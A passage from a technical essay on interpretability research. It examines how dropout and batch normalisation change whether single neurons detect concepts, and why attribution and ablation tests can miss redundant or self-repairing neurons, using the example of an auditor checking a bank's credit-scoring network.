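Marshall and Kirchner's proof is also difficult to apply to ReLU layers. It uses activations that are never exactly zero, so a zero always means that dropout has erased a neuron. ReLU neurons are often zero anyway, and later layers receive the same zero whether dropout has removed a neuron or the neuron is off. Recovering A from B and AB also requires multiplication, which a linear output can't perform.

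In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro had explored the same idea with neurons that randomly flip sign. In one of their networks, at most one neuron failed in each half of a six-neuron layer, and the network learned to store three copies of a signal in each half. So error correction and copying are compatible, and which one a network learns may depend on the kind of noise and on the layers available to decode the result.

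Finding polysemantic neurons in a network trained with dropout would not show why they are polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Bereska and Gavves discuss three competing explanations for such neurons: a rotated basis, redundancy caused by noise in training, and a shortage of neurons.

### What a search and an ablation would find

The accounts make different predictions for a concept that the network uses:

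| Account | Search by activation scores | Removing one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Copies reduce variance | Finds k detectors | Removes 1/k of the signal |
| Neurons cannot rely on partners | Finds more detectors, which need not be copies | Removes that neuron's contribution without disabling the others |
| Duplicated local codes survive | Finds a few detectors for the concept | Has little effect while another copy remains |
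| Equal shares through mixing | May find strong concepts and miss weak ones | Slightly weakens several concepts |
| Error correction | Finds fewer detectors and more polysemantic neurons | Has little effect if the other neurons can repair the loss |

If dropout has made the network stop using the concept, both tests and any probe should find nothing, unless the layer still carries the information.

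Most of these accounts predict that removing one neuron will have little effect. Dropout also gives a reason to expect this, because it constantly zeroes neurons during training, so the network learns to perform well when some are missing. A weak effect from ablating single neurons is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use a concept.

Activation scores better distinguish copying from spreading. If many neurons detect the concept but removing any one of them has little effect, that would suggest copies. The auditor could then remove several together. If the output weights ten copies equally, removing three should reduce the signal by 30 per cent, and removing all ten should eliminate it. With the code A, B and AB, losing any one neuron does no lasting damage, but losing two destroys at least one of the concepts.

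If the auditor finds no detectors and no important single neurons, the concept may be absent, but mixing and error correction could produce the same results. The auditor cannot tell which has happened from knowing that the developer used dropout, because the theories conflict on whether dropout makes detectors more or less common.

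## Experiments on dropout and batch normalisation

Researchers have tested these theories in at least three experiments by training a network with and without dropout and counting the detectors in each version. The results differed. In one experiment, dropout left far fewer detectors. In another, it produced more detectors for objects but fewer for textures, and in the third, its effect depended on the dropout rate. Several other experiments measured related properties, such as how much information neurons share.

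### Dropout in the searched layer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Their baseline used dropout in fc6 and fc7, two fully connected layers after the convolutional ones. In a second network they also applied dropout to conv5, dropping a random half of its channels in each training batch.

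Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable neurons at conv5 in the second network. The researchers also zeroed neurons one at a time and recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any class. In ordinary AlexNet, this drop was over 10 per cent for more than half of conv5's neurons. With dropout in conv5, it was much smaller for every neuron.

Copies of a detector would also make single ablations harmless, but Network Dissection would then find more detectors. The two results fit a code that spreads each concept over many neurons. AlexNet is a chain of layers, so everything has to pass through conv5, and the network's accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. It therefore can't have lost most of what it needs to recognise scenes, though it may have lost some concepts that matter little for that task. Training probes on conv5 would have helped to distinguish lost concepts from ones spread over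 many neurons.

Single neurons in conv4, which had no dropout, became more important to particular classes than in the baseline. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation. An auditor who finds nothing in a layer trained with dropout should therefore also search the layer before it.

### Dropout in later layers

Bau and colleagues also searched conv5 of AlexNet, but they varied the dropout in the fully connected layers. Their baseline was trained with dropout on 205 kinds of scene. A variant trained without dropout had more texture detectors in conv5 but fewer object detectors. They also retrained the baseline from three other random starting points and got similar numbers of detectors each time, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference.

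In this experiment, dropout made objects easier to find in single neurons. This may be because dropout discourages co-adapted neurons, which fc6 would need to assemble an object from textures. A network that has already computed the object in conv5 needs them less. An auditor would have more success finding "dog" in the dropout network, but might have less success finding "striped".

Accuracy complicates both comparisons, because in each one the network with more object detectors was also more accurate. The AlexNet without dropout classified 49.2 per cent of scenes correctly, against 50.0 per cent for the baseline. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) describes a way to control for this. Networks with three layers of 800 ReLU neurons were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested on how well the pattern of active and inactive neurons identified the digit.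 Each network was trained without dropout until its validation error stopped improving, then trained again with dropout from the same starting weights. When the dropout training was stopped at a similar validation error, the patterns were about as informative as those from training without dropout. They became more informative only as dropout training continued and the error fell. Some apparent effects of dropout on a network's code may therefore come from the network being better at its task.

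### Local codes at five dropout rates

*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* gives the most detailed counts, from 1,290 small networks trained at five dropout rates. Each network had one hidden layer. The inputs were strings of 500 bits in 10 classes. All members of a class shared a block of 50 bits that were always on, and most of the other bits were random. The correct output for each class was a 50-bit code with 25 bits on.

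The researchers counted a hidden neuron as a local code only if its activations for one class were all higher, or all lower, than its activations for every other class. The gap also had to exceed 0.05 on the 0-to-1 activation scale.

| Dropout rate | Networks | Mean local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
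| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

With so many networks, even the small dip at 20 per cent is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But at dropout rates between 20 and 50 per cent, which the paper gives as the normal range, the mean stayed within about an eighth of its value without dropout. The large increases came at 70 and 90 per cent, rates that developers generally avoid because they slow training.

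At 90 per cent dropout there were about seven local codes per class on average, so many must have duplicated others for the same class. The average doesn't show how evenly the codes were spread across the classes. At least one network at this rate had no local codes, so a search of its hidden neurons would have found nothing for any of the ten classes, even though the paper reports that every network classified its inputs perfectly.

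Local codes became rarer when the researchers randomly switched off bits in the shared blocks, and disappeared when the rate reached about 40 per cent. They also became much rarer when the network had one output neuron for each class instead of a 50-bit output code. The researchers tested both changes without dropout, so it is unclear whether dropout would still increase the number of local codes in an ordinary classifier, which has one output per class.

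### Evidence of copying

Other researchers have looked for copies without counting detectors. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) record each neuron as +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, then multiply the values within a group of neurons. In the first layer of the bank's network, the product of A and B is −1 for every woman and +1 for every man, although neither neuron alone distinguishes them. Their method searches for groups whose products closely follow the network's output. It leaves out neurons that only duplicate information the group already carries, and lists them separately as redundant.

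When Reing and colleagues increased dropout in an MNIST classifier, the groups of neurons in a hidden layer became smaller and the number of redundant neurons rose. This suggests that dropout made the network copy information across individual neurons instead of encoding it jointly in several, which would make a single-neuron search more likely to succeed. However, the method measures information relevant to identifying the digit, and an auditor's concept may have little to do with the output.

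Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, measured how much information neurons share. Total correlation is the sum of the neurons' separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty, so it is zero if the neurons are independent. They trained ten pairs of MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers and ten with three. Within each pair, both networks started from the same weights, but only one used dropout, at 50 per cent. They then estimated the total correlation for a set of images that mostly showed 4s and 9s:

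| Hidden layer | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| First of two | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Second of two | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| First of three | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Second of three | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Third of three | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled the shared information in later layers but slightly reduced it in the first. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts simple, sparse features that gain little from duplication.

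They interpret the increase as redundancy, which can exist without copies. The two three-neuron codes from the discussion of noisy channels show this. One stores A, A and B, and the other stores A, B and their product AB. In both codes each neuron has 1 bit of uncertainty and the three together have 2 bits, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The extra neuron is a second detector for A in the first code but detects neither concept in the second. An auditor therefore can't tell from doubled total correlation whether to expect more detectors.

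Weights give more direct evidence of copying. Zhang and Xu started ReLU networks from random weights that ordinary training changes very little. With dropout, these networks clearly condensed, meaning that many neurons came to respond to nearly the same pattern. They then tested whether the penalty they had derived accounts for dropout's effects. On the first 1,000 MNIST images, networks of 1,000 neurons reached over 88 per cent test accuracy with either dropout or the penalty alone, compared with 79 per cent with neither. These networks had plenty of spare neurons, so copying used little of the capacity they needed.

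Copying may also stop once a network has enough copies to cope with the dropout rate. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with 10, 20 and 30 per cent dropout, then removed more and more neurons in random order. The networks lost little training accuracy until the share of neurons removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy quickly. Those trained on the true labels were much more robust, to about the same degree at all three dropout rates.

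If a developer used 20 per cent dropout, an auditor who removes a random 15 per cent of a layer's neurons and sees no change has learned little, because training already prepared the network for such losses. A better test is to remove all the neurons suspected of detecting the same concept together. If ten neurons detect women, 20 per cent dropout removes all ten at once in only about one training step in ten million, so training would have done little to prepare the network for losing them all.

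### Fewer features, and features along the axes

Dropout can also reduce the number of effective features, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found in networks with 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden neurons and dropout rates from 0 to 90 per cent. The networks learned three tasks, each of which was to decide whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden activations, calculated each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and defined the effective number as:

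F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. Dropout reduced F by up to 50 per cent, most sharply in the narrow networks. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

F can fall without any feature disappearing. If one of the four features accounts for 70 per cent of the activation and the others for 10 per cent each, F falls to 2.6 although all four are still there. But accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the networks probably lost some useful features. If a search of such a network finds no neuron for a concept, the network may lack the concept.

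Dropout can also change the directions that represent features. In the small superposition models of Elhage and colleagues, the compressed layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, but adding dropout there creates one. When features are rarely active, low dropout rates turn their directions away from the axes, while rates above about 50 per cent align them with the axes. The effect is weak or absent when features are active more often.

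A small calculation explains the effect of low rates. Suppose there are two features and two neurons, and only the first feature is active. If each feature has its own neuron, dropout adds an average squared error of p ÷ (1 − p), as it did for a single dog detector. If both features use both neurons equally, along directions at right angles, the error in the first feature's output is half as large. The other half appears in the second feature's output, where the ReLU halves it by removing negative values. The total is 0.75 × p ÷ (1 − p), so mixing is better. But this is true at every dropout rate, so the alignment at high rates must have another cause.

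These models also keep fewer features. With five rarely active features and two neurons, the network keeps all five without dropout. At 40 per cent dropout it keeps at most four, in opposite pairs along the two axes. A search that counts both unusually high and unusually low activations would find those four and correctly show that the fifth is missing. At low dropout rates, the features lie between the axes, and the same search could easily miss features that the network has kept.

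### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, another common training method, takes each neuron's activations over the current batch of training examples, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The evidence on its effects is more consistent than the evidence on dropout, and suggests that it makes single neurons less specialised.

When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, conv5 had substantially fewer detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. So a more accurate network doesn't always have more detectors. Zhou and colleagues made the same change and found that removing a single neuron from any convolutional layer did less damage to particular classes, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

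Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, by evening out the scale of activations, lets training rotate a layer's axes more easily, which would have an effect like their random rotations. They offer this only as an intuition. Batch normalisation treats each neuron separately, so it does not rotate the axes itself.

Morcos and colleagues trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalisation made these networks more robust to removing neurons. It also lowered the neurons' class selectivity, but raised the mutual information between their activations and the image's class. An example with four equally common classes (dogs, cats, cars and boats) shows how both can happen:

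| Neuron is on for | Class selectivity | Information about the class | Information about "dog or not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1.00 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| dogs and cats | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.31 bits |

The second neuron carries more information about the four classes together but less about dogs. An auditor interested in one concept needs the last column, because mutual information with the full set of classes can rise even as that concept becomes harder to read from any single neuron.

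Networks with batch normalisation can still have detectors. When Bau and colleagues compared architectures, ResNet-152, a much deeper network that uses batch normalisation, had more distinct detectors than VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet. These results are also weak evidence about language models, because the usual normalisation step in a transformer doesn't use averages over a batch.

### Why the experiments disagree

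Only three of the dropout experiments counted single-neuron detectors:

| Experiment | Dropout compared | Layer searched | Output | Effect of dropout on detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0% and 50% in conv5 | conv5 | One neuron for each of 365 scenes | Far fewer |
| Bau and colleagues | With and without, in later layers | conv5 | One neuron for each of 205 scenes | More for objects, fewer for textures |
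| *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* | 0% to 90% in the hidden layer | The hidden layer | 50-bit codes for 10 classes | Slightly fewer at 20%, more from 50% |

The two AlexNet experiments used the same architecture, layer and scoring method, so the position of the dropout is the best explanation for their different results. Dropout in conv5 scattered the concepts there, while dropout after conv5 added no noise to that layer. But position can't explain the third result, because those researchers also counted detectors in the layer with dropout and found many more at high rates.

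The dropout rate does not explain the difference either. At a rate of 50 per cent, AlexNet's conv5 lost many of its detectors, while the small networks gained about 12 per cent. Within a given design, the rate still affects the results, both in the local-code counts and in the superposition models.

Spare capacity is a more promising explanation. The small networks had far more hidden neurons than the ten classes they had to separate, so they had room for several detectors per class. AlexNet's conv5 has only 256 channels to help recognise 365 types of scene containing many kinds of object, which leaves less room for copies. Two other results fit this account. Wide networks lost fewer effective features to dropout than narrow ones, and many more detectors appeared when Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the width of conv5. Widening it further, to 1,024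 or 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts detected.

Larger layers don't always contain more detectors, though. In the small networks trained without dropout, the number of local codes peaked at about 1,000 hidden neurons and fell in larger layers. None of these experiments settles the question, because none varied width and dropout together and counted detectors in every combination.

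AlexNet's output code may also contribute, because it has one output neuron per class, an arrangement that sharply reduced local codes in the small networks. The comparison is loose, because the local codes in the small networks stood for output classes, whereas most of the concepts that Network Dissection looks for in AlexNet, such as lamps or stripes, are not output classes.

Different definitions of a detector are a less likely cause. The small-network study required perfect separation, while Network Dissection accepts a modest overlap between the marked pixels and the labels. If dropout replaced each perfect detector with several imperfect ones, the strict count should fall and the lenient count should rise. But at 50 per cent dropout in the searched layer, the strict count rose and the lenient count fell. Definitions matter more when someone mistakes a measure such as total correlation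 for a count of detectors.

### Dropout in language models

Developers of language models used dropout sparingly and have mostly given it up for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 10 per cent, but the developers of LLaMA report no dropout. Large models are typically trained on each text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit, which dropout was meant to prevent.

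Liu and colleagues tested this choice. They pretrained BERT with no dropout and with 10 per cent dropout, and Pythia, a family of text-generating models, with rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Models without dropout predicted text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at recognising grammatical sentences, and the BERT models were better at answering questions. Applying dropout only for the first 35 per cent of training was worse than not using it.

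They then tested how easily they could edit facts in the BERT models. They shuffled the answers to factual prompts, trained an editor to make the model produce the new answers, and checked whether the edits also worked for phrasings the editor had not seen. One editor, MEND, changes a model's weights using the gradients from ordinary fine-tuning. With enough training, it succeeded significantly more often on models pretrained without dropout. The other, ReFT, adjusts activations within a small set of directions instead of changing the weights. It worked about equally well on both kinds of model.

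The researchers hypothesise that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit to one copy leaves the others in place. The difference between the editors is consistent with this, because an editor that adjusts activations may not need to find every copy. But the researchers did not look for copies, and the models without dropout were also better language models, which might have made them easier to edit. Even so, erasing a fact by changing a few neurons in a model trained with dropout may leave a copy elsewhere in the model.

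An auditor of a recent large language model will therefore often not need to account for dropout in pretraining. Even then, failing to find a neuron for a concept is not much stronger evidence that the model lacks it, because superposition can distribute a concept across neurons without dropout. Arora and colleagues needed a group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a family whose developers reported no dropout for the original models.

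### What to look up in the training record

The statement that a developer "used dropout" leaves out most of what an auditor needs. The training record should also show:

- the rate in each layer, and whether dropout removed single neurons or whole channels;
- the stages of training that used it, since Liu and colleagues, for example, switched it on for fine-tuning even in models they had pretrained without it;
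- the type of normalisation and the layers that had it;
- the width of each layer and the form of the output.

A model's configuration files are a better source than its published description for whether it was trained with dropout. As Zhang and Xu point out, PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, applies dropout to transformers by default, so a developer may have used it without deciding to. The absence of dropout from a paper's description is therefore weak evidence that none was used.

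If the record for the bank's network shows 50 per cent dropout in the layer that the auditor searched, the auditor should search the layer before it, test combinations of neurons, and remove suspected copies together. If the record shows dropout only in later layers, the AlexNet result gives some reason to hope for clearer detectors, but that result comes from a single architecture trained on photographs.

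A network this small also takes little compute to retrain. The bank could train several versions on the same applications, with and without dropout and from different starting weights, and the auditor could run the same search on each. If a probe predicts sex equally well from every version but only some versions have a neuron that detects women, the result of the search depends on how training happened to arrange the neurons, not on whether the network has the concept.

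## Testing neurons by attribution and ablation

The bank's auditor could find ten neurons that detect women and still not know whether any of them affects a credit score. Attribution and ablation address that question. Researchers also use these methods to search for neurons, ranking them by their effect on an output that requires the concept. Even if every neuron has a small effect, the network may still use the concept through redundant copies.

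### Gradients, integrated gradients and conductance

A simple attribution score multiplies a neuron's activation a by the gradient of the output F:

score = a × ∂F/∂a

If the activation is 2 and the output rises by 3 for each unit of activation, the score is 6. Switching the neuron off would lower the output by 6 if the gradient stayed constant as the activation fell from 2 to 0.

In a network with activation functions, a neuron's score, its gradient times its activation, often differs from the effect of removing the neuron. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, discuss saturation, in which an output stops responding to a neuron it depends on. Suppose a hidden neuron's activation h is twice the input x, and the output is min(h, 1). At x = 1 the output is capped at 1, so the gradient and the score are zero, although removing the neuron would lower the output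 to 0. The score can also be far too high. If the output is ReLU(h − 1) and h is 1.01, the score is 1.01, although removing the neuron would lower the output by only 0.01.

Integrated gradients avoid both errors by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This scores an input feature i, such as a pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues extend it to a hidden neuron by counting only the influence that passes through the neuron, which they call its conductance:

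Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

In the saturated example, x rises from a baseline of 0 to 1. The gradient ∂h/∂x is always 2, and ∂F/∂h is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. The conductance is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole output.

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. An auditor can use it to check a null result. Suppose the baseline is a man's application, and a similar one from a woman scores 20 points lower. If 1,024 neurons share the difference equally, each has a conductance of only about −0.02, but the total is still −20. The neurons together account for the 20-point difference, though it may not be due to sex, because the two applications may differ in other ways.

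Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores of a filter's importance with the effect of removing filters one at a time from an image classifier, using 100 photographs. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for a related measure, internal influence, and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that the comparison favours gradient × activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. Agreement between gradient × activation and single-filter removal is therefore weak confirmation of a null result, since both can miss the same neurons.

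### Ablation and the choice of replacement value

If v is the value that replaces a neuron's activation a, the effect of ablation is:

effect = F(x) − F(x, with a set to v)

Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average activation over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input. Researchers often choose that input deliberately and call this patching. For example, they might replace the activations for "The managers" with those for "The manager".

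The choice can change the conclusion. Suppose half of the bank's applicants are women. Neuron W is 1 for women and 0 for men, neuron K is 1 for everyone, and each lowers the credit score by 20 points when it is 1.

| Replacement | Effect of replacing W | Effect of replacing K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Women gain 20 points, men's scores stay the same | Everyone gains 20 points |
| Mean | Women gain 10 points, men lose 10 | None |
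| Value from a random applicant | Half the women gain 20 points, half the men lose 20 | None |

All three replacements remove the average gap between men and women that W causes. But zero ablation also makes K look important, even though K contains no information about sex.

Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the neuron's default value. Mean ablation can also produce unnatural activations. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, for example, setting both to their means puts them at its centre, which no real input does. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* reports that mean ablation damaged convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 significantly more than zero ablation did. This may be because zero is a common activation after a ReLU, while a whole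 feature map of averages is unusual.

### Two neurons that do the same job

Let a and b each be 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and let the output be:

y = min(1, a + b)

For a dog, a = b = 1 and y = 1. The gradient is zero for both neurons because a + b = 2, which is above the ceiling. Zeroing either neuron alone leaves y at 1 because the other is enough to reach the ceiling, but zeroing both reduces y to 0.

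Integrated gradients can reveal both neurons. If the path raises a and b together from 0 to 1, y rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. Each neuron has a gradient of 1 for half the path, so each scores ½. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives the same scores. It is the average amount a neuron adds to y when the neurons are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order. The first neuron switched on adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages ½.

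The results are different if the output needs both neurons, as in y = ab:

| Test on a dog image | Each neuron's result for min(1, a + b) | Each neuron's result for ab |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 1 |
| Zeroing one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Switching one on when both are off | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, both neurons moving | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Each test thus finds neurons that the other misses. Switching a neuron on finds copies, and zeroing finds partners. Mueller recommends using both, but even together they can fail. Suppose three neurons all turn on for dogs, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are on. Zeroing one leaves two on, so the output stays 1. Switching one on when all are off leaves the output at 0. Both tests therefore miss all three neurons, though each has a Shapley value of ⅓.

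Integrated gradients depend on the baseline. If half the images show dogs, a and b each average 0.5. On a path from these averages to a dog image, a + b never falls below 1, so both neurons score zero. Mean ablation has the same problem, since setting both neurons to 0.5 leaves y at 1 for dogs. The same ablation raises y from 0 to 1 for all other images, so an auditor who tests only dogs would miss the effect.

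The path also has to change the neurons' activations together. Some methods scale one neuron from zero to its normal activation and hold the rest fixed. Integrating the gradient along that path gives the difference between the outputs at its two ends, which is the effect of zeroing the neuron. In the example with copies, this version of integrated gradients gives both neurons a score of zero.

Testing groups of neurons would solve the problem, but there are too many groups to test them all. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. At 1,000 tests a second, the triples would take 132 days, and groups of four would take about 370 years. Exact Shapley values take no less computation, because they require the output for every subset of neurons, although researchers can estimate them by sampling orderings of the neurons.

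A greedy search repeatedly removes whichever remaining neuron has the largest effect. This takes far fewer tests than trying every combination of neurons. But if neurons a and b are exact copies, removing any single neuron has no effect, so the search cannot tell which to remove first. Activation scores are a better starting point, because a and b both respond to dogs.

### Missed causes and self-repair

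Mueller argues that this is a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which treat something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. In a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock was a cause.

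Simultaneous causes of this kind are rare in everyday life, but Mueller expects them to be common in neural networks, where thousands of neurons act at once. As evidence of redundancy, he cites studies in which researchers removed parts of trained networks, or trained smaller networks to imitate them, without losing much performance. Networks may also encode some kinds of concept more redundantly than others. Single ablations would then consistently miss those kinds, whereas random misses might be acceptable.

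One objection is that effects in neural networks are matters of degree. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only neurons whose effect exceeds a threshold, which brings back the yes-or-no problem. But he concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same output usually add together, so each has a measurable effect. Exact copies whose combined effect is capped, as in min(1, a + b), may therefore be an extreme case, and partial redundancy may be more common.

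There is better evidence for pre-emption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. Suppose d is an earlier neuron that is 1 for dogs, a copies d, and b is a backup:

b = 0.7 × ReLU(d − a), and y = a + b

On a dog image, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *y* is 1. Zeroing *a* turns on the backup, *b*, so *y* falls only to 0.7. The measured effect of *a* is therefore 0.3, although *a* was supplying the entire output. Zeroing *b* changes *y* only if *a* is already zeroed. Activation scores can't find *b* because it is 0 on every ordinary image. An auditor can measure what *a* normally contributes by holding *b* at 0 while zeroing *a*, which takes *y* to 0.

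Language models contain such backups. As Mueller notes, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, attention heads that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally do a task. McGrath and colleagues described a similar form of self-repair, the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. They observed it even in models trained without dropout, so knowing that a model was trained without dropout doesn't rule out self-repair.

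Mueller also warns that A can cause B, and B cause C, without A causing C. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and ducking saves the hiker's life, it doesn't follow that the boulder saved the hiker. Likewise, a neuron can have little effect on the output even though it strongly affects a later neuron that strongly affects the output. Ablating it then gives a null result, even though the network's later layers respond to it.

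Measuring an outcome earlier in the network than the model's prediction can reveal features that the analysis would otherwise miss. Researchers had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists, and found a feature for "the next item" that no earlier features seemed to cause. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's prediction, and found earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

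### The dispute over selective neurons

The outcome also explains an apparent contradiction about whether selective neurons matter. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared each neuron's class selectivity with how much removing it hurt the network's overall performance. The correlation was only 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST. In one trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage, though this pattern came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that research focused on highly selective neurons might be misleading.

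Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing an AlexNet neuron that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23 ÷ 365 = 0.06 points, and gains on other classes can offset even that. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that removing a more selective neuron tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. The two sets of results are compatible because a neuron can matter a lot for one class and have little effect on the average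 across all classes.

An auditor looking for a single concept therefore needs to measure an outcome that depends on it. If the auditor removes a neuron that lowers women's scores by 20 points, the bank's overall accuracy at predicting defaults might barely change, especially if few applicants are women. The auditor would see the effect immediately in the difference between women's and men's scores.

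Zhou and colleagues also used a greedy search to remove the neurons that mattered most to each class. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 per cent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. Single neurons in this network had measurable effects, so the search could find a first neuron to remove. The results suggest that each class depends on a group of neurons.

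A follow-up study, *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need class-selective neurons by adding a term to the training loss that penalised class selectivity. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, or by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2 per cent. Further checks suggested that the penalty had not simply moved the selectivity from single neurons to linear combinations of neurons. A search for class-selective neurons in such a network would find almost none, even though the network distinguishes its ten classes well.

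### Knowledge neurons

The best-known search by attribution is in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), where Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons in BERT that express particular facts. They used prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and phrased each fact in several ways. For every neuron in the model's MLPs, they scaled the activation from zero to its normal value and added up the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way.

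For each phrasing of a fact, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. From these, they kept only the neurons that appeared in a large enough share of the phrasings. They started this share at 70 per cent and adjusted it for each relation, such as "capital of", until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

The neurons do affect the answers. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, compared with 1.5 per cent for neurons chosen by activation alone. Doubling their activations raised that probability by 31 per cent. When Dai and colleagues edited the weights leading out of these neurons to replace a fact with a false one, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34 per cent of cases, but it never did when they edited random neurons instead.

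The knowledge-neuron procedure has two limitations for an auditor who wants to show that a fact is absent. Because it scales one neuron at a time, its score is approximately the effect of zeroing that neuron, so it can miss a fact that several neurons store redundantly. It also isn't designed to return a null result, because the first cut-off is relative to the highest-scoring neuron, however weak, and the second is adjusted until enough neurons pass. If it found no knowledge neurons for a fact, that would mainly show that no neuron stood out across the fact's phrasings.

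*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. It found one neuron in BERT for singular determiners ("this" and "that") and another for plural ones ("these" and "those"). Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that were not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". But it also affected "scattered", which often appears before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode patterns in which words occur together, not knowledge of a rule.

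Zeroing the neurons also rarely changed the model's choice. On the test with "this" and "these", BERT's accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent, the largest drop among the four tests the paper highlights. For factual knowledge, the paper cites results by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

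The disagreement comes partly from measuring different outcomes, since a large change in probability can leave the most likely answer the same. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. Lowering the first by 29 per cent gives 0.64, so it is still the most likely answer. A developer who wants to detect whether neurons contribute to a fact should measure probabilities, which can show effects too small to change the answer. To check that the fact is gone, the developer also needs to test whether the model can still produce it.

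Researchers should also ask for the fact in different ways. Niu and colleagues tested ROME, another editing method, which changes MLP weights. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital, the model still described Ottawa as the capital when the prompt began with "Ottawa". A null result with one phrasing therefore did not rule out the model expressing the same fact with another.

### The 2026 work on neuron circuits

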